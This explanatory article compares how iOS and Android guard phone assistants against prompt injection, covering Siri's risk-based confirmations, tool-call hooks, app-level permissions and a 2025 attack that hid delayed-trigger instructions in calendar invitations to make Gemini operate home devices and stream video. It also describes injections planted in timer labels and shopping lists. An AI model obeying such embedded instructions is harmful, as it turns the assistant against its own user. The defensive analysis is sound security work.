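Apple recommends starting with deterministic defences, because developers can audit them and reason about what they guarantee. It treats probabilistic defences as an addition. One example is spotlighting, in which a developer puts tags around untrusted text to warn the model, but an attacker may be able to write text that cancels the warning.

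### When Siri asks for confirmation

iOS doesn't ask the user to confirm every action. It estimates the risk first:

1. Siri's model chooses an app's action and fills in the parameters.
2. iOS looks up the risk data that Apple has attached to the action's schema. Deleting things, sending data out and changing shared content all count as risky.
3. iOS combines this with the current state of the system.
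4. If the risk is high, iOS asks the user to confirm. If the user refuses, the action never runs.

An action that seems safe, such as creating a timer, can become dangerous because of the data it leaves in the system. The timer schema includes an optional label, and an injection could get Siri to write an instruction there. When the user later asks for a list of timers, the label enters the context of a new conversation, and the attack continues. A shopping list could carry an instruction in the same way.

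Apple doesn't specify what counts as the system's state, but the timer example suggests it includes whether the model may have read something untrusted. If so, the design resembles the integrity labels in FIDES. But FIDES applies a fixed policy to an untrusted context, while iOS asks the user, and people approve most prompts. Asking only when the risk is high should at least make each prompt more noticeable. Apple gives no figures in the session for how often the prompts appear or how often people refuse.

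Apple supplies the risk data instead of the developer, which is an improvement on MCP, where servers label their own tools. But the data describes the schema, not the developer's code, so an action that used the timer schema and secretly uploaded the user's photos would still have a timer's risk rating. The sandbox, the photo permission and App Review would have to prevent the theft, as they would for any other app.

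Siri also works on the lock screen, so anyone who picks up a phone could give it commands. Each schema has a default rule about whether the user must unlock the phone first. A developer can make the rule stricter, but an app that loosens it won't build. For an action without a schema, the developer sets the rule. These rules don't depend on the model's judgement, and they mainly protect against a person holding a locked phone. They don't stop an injection that arrives while the owner is using the phone.

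### Agents inside one app

Developers can also build an agent into their own app. Apple's Foundation Models framework lets them insert ordinary code at fixed points in the agent's work, including before every tool call. In the Loose Leaf app, this code checks whether the call would order tea, which costs money, and if so asks the user to approve it. If the user refuses, the code raises an error and the order isn't placed.

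Every call passes through this point, so the developer writes the check only once, whereas each of Android's system services needed its own. The developer still has to include every dangerous tool in the check, because any tool left out runs without a prompt.

Just before the model reads the conversation, the developer's code can also tag posts from the public feed as untrusted or replace personal details with a placeholder. If the code finds all the personal details, the model can't reveal them. The changes normally last for only one step, so the code has to make them again before the next.

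Loose Leaf uses one tool both to post a message to the public feed and to return other people's new posts. An agent that only needs to read the feed can therefore also publish private information. Apple identifies the danger of a leak through public posts. A developer could reduce that danger by splitting the tool in two and leaving out the posting tool when a task doesn't need it.

O'Reilly's bike-sharing agent on Android is a safer arrangement. It uses Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone, and its only tools are three of the app's own functions, which list bike-sharing networks and stations. Like the separate models in IsolateGPT, it has no access to other apps' functions, so it couldn't send an email even if someone planted an injection in a station's name. It also couldn't add a bike ride to the user's calendar, which is the kind of task people want a general assistant for.

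### Approving apps or approving actions

Google and Apple have built on different parts of their older systems. AppFunctions relies on Android's checks of which app is calling which, so its main question for the user is whether an assistant can use an app at all. Apple attaches its rules to individual actions, as it did with entitlements for particular operations. The designs look like this in practice:

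| | AppFunctions | Computer Control | App Intents with schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the possible actions | The app's developer | Nobody in advance; the assistant uses the app's screen | Apple defines the schema, and the developer writes the code |
| Who can call them | Privileged system apps that Android recognises as agents | An assistant pre-installed by the phone's maker | Siri, along with other system features |
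| What the user approves | An assistant's access to an app, often granted by default | Access to the chosen apps, and purchases in Gemini's case | Actions that iOS considers risky at that moment |

Approving apps is easier to understand and firmly limits what an injection can reach. But a mail app contains both harmless and dangerous actions, and users should be able to let an assistant search the inbox without letting it send messages. Apple's approach can treat these actions differently, though it depends on rating their risk correctly and on the user noticing when a familiar request has the wrong recipient.

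The approaches could work together. Android could keep its limits on apps and also ask about risky functions, while iOS could let users exclude an app from a task before Siri reads anything. For the umbrella question, the app limits would keep the assistant out of the notes app, and the request for confirmation would catch an unexpected attempt to send mail.

### An attack by calendar invitation

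Researchers had already attacked a phone assistant in the way Apple describes. In 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair sent Gemini users calendar invitations with instructions hidden in them. The user only had to ask what was on their calendar for Gemini to read the instructions along with the events.

Some of the instructions told Gemini to wait to act until the user wrote something ordinary, such as "thanks". The researchers got Gemini to open a connected window shutter and turn on a boiler. On a phone, they made it open a web address that started a Zoom call and streamed the user's video. Verifying the link wouldn't have prevented this, because both the link and the Zoom app that Android opened were genuine.

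The team demonstrated 14 attacks across Gemini's website, its phone app and Google Assistant. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk to users, based on their own assessment of severity and likelihood rather than on how often attacks succeeded. The work predates Gemini's screen automation and the newest controls in Android 17.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and published them that August. Google responded with classifiers to detect injected instructions, stricter handling of web addresses and more confirmations for sensitive actions. Restricting which addresses Gemini can open is the closest of these to a traditional phone defence, because code can enforce the restriction even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.
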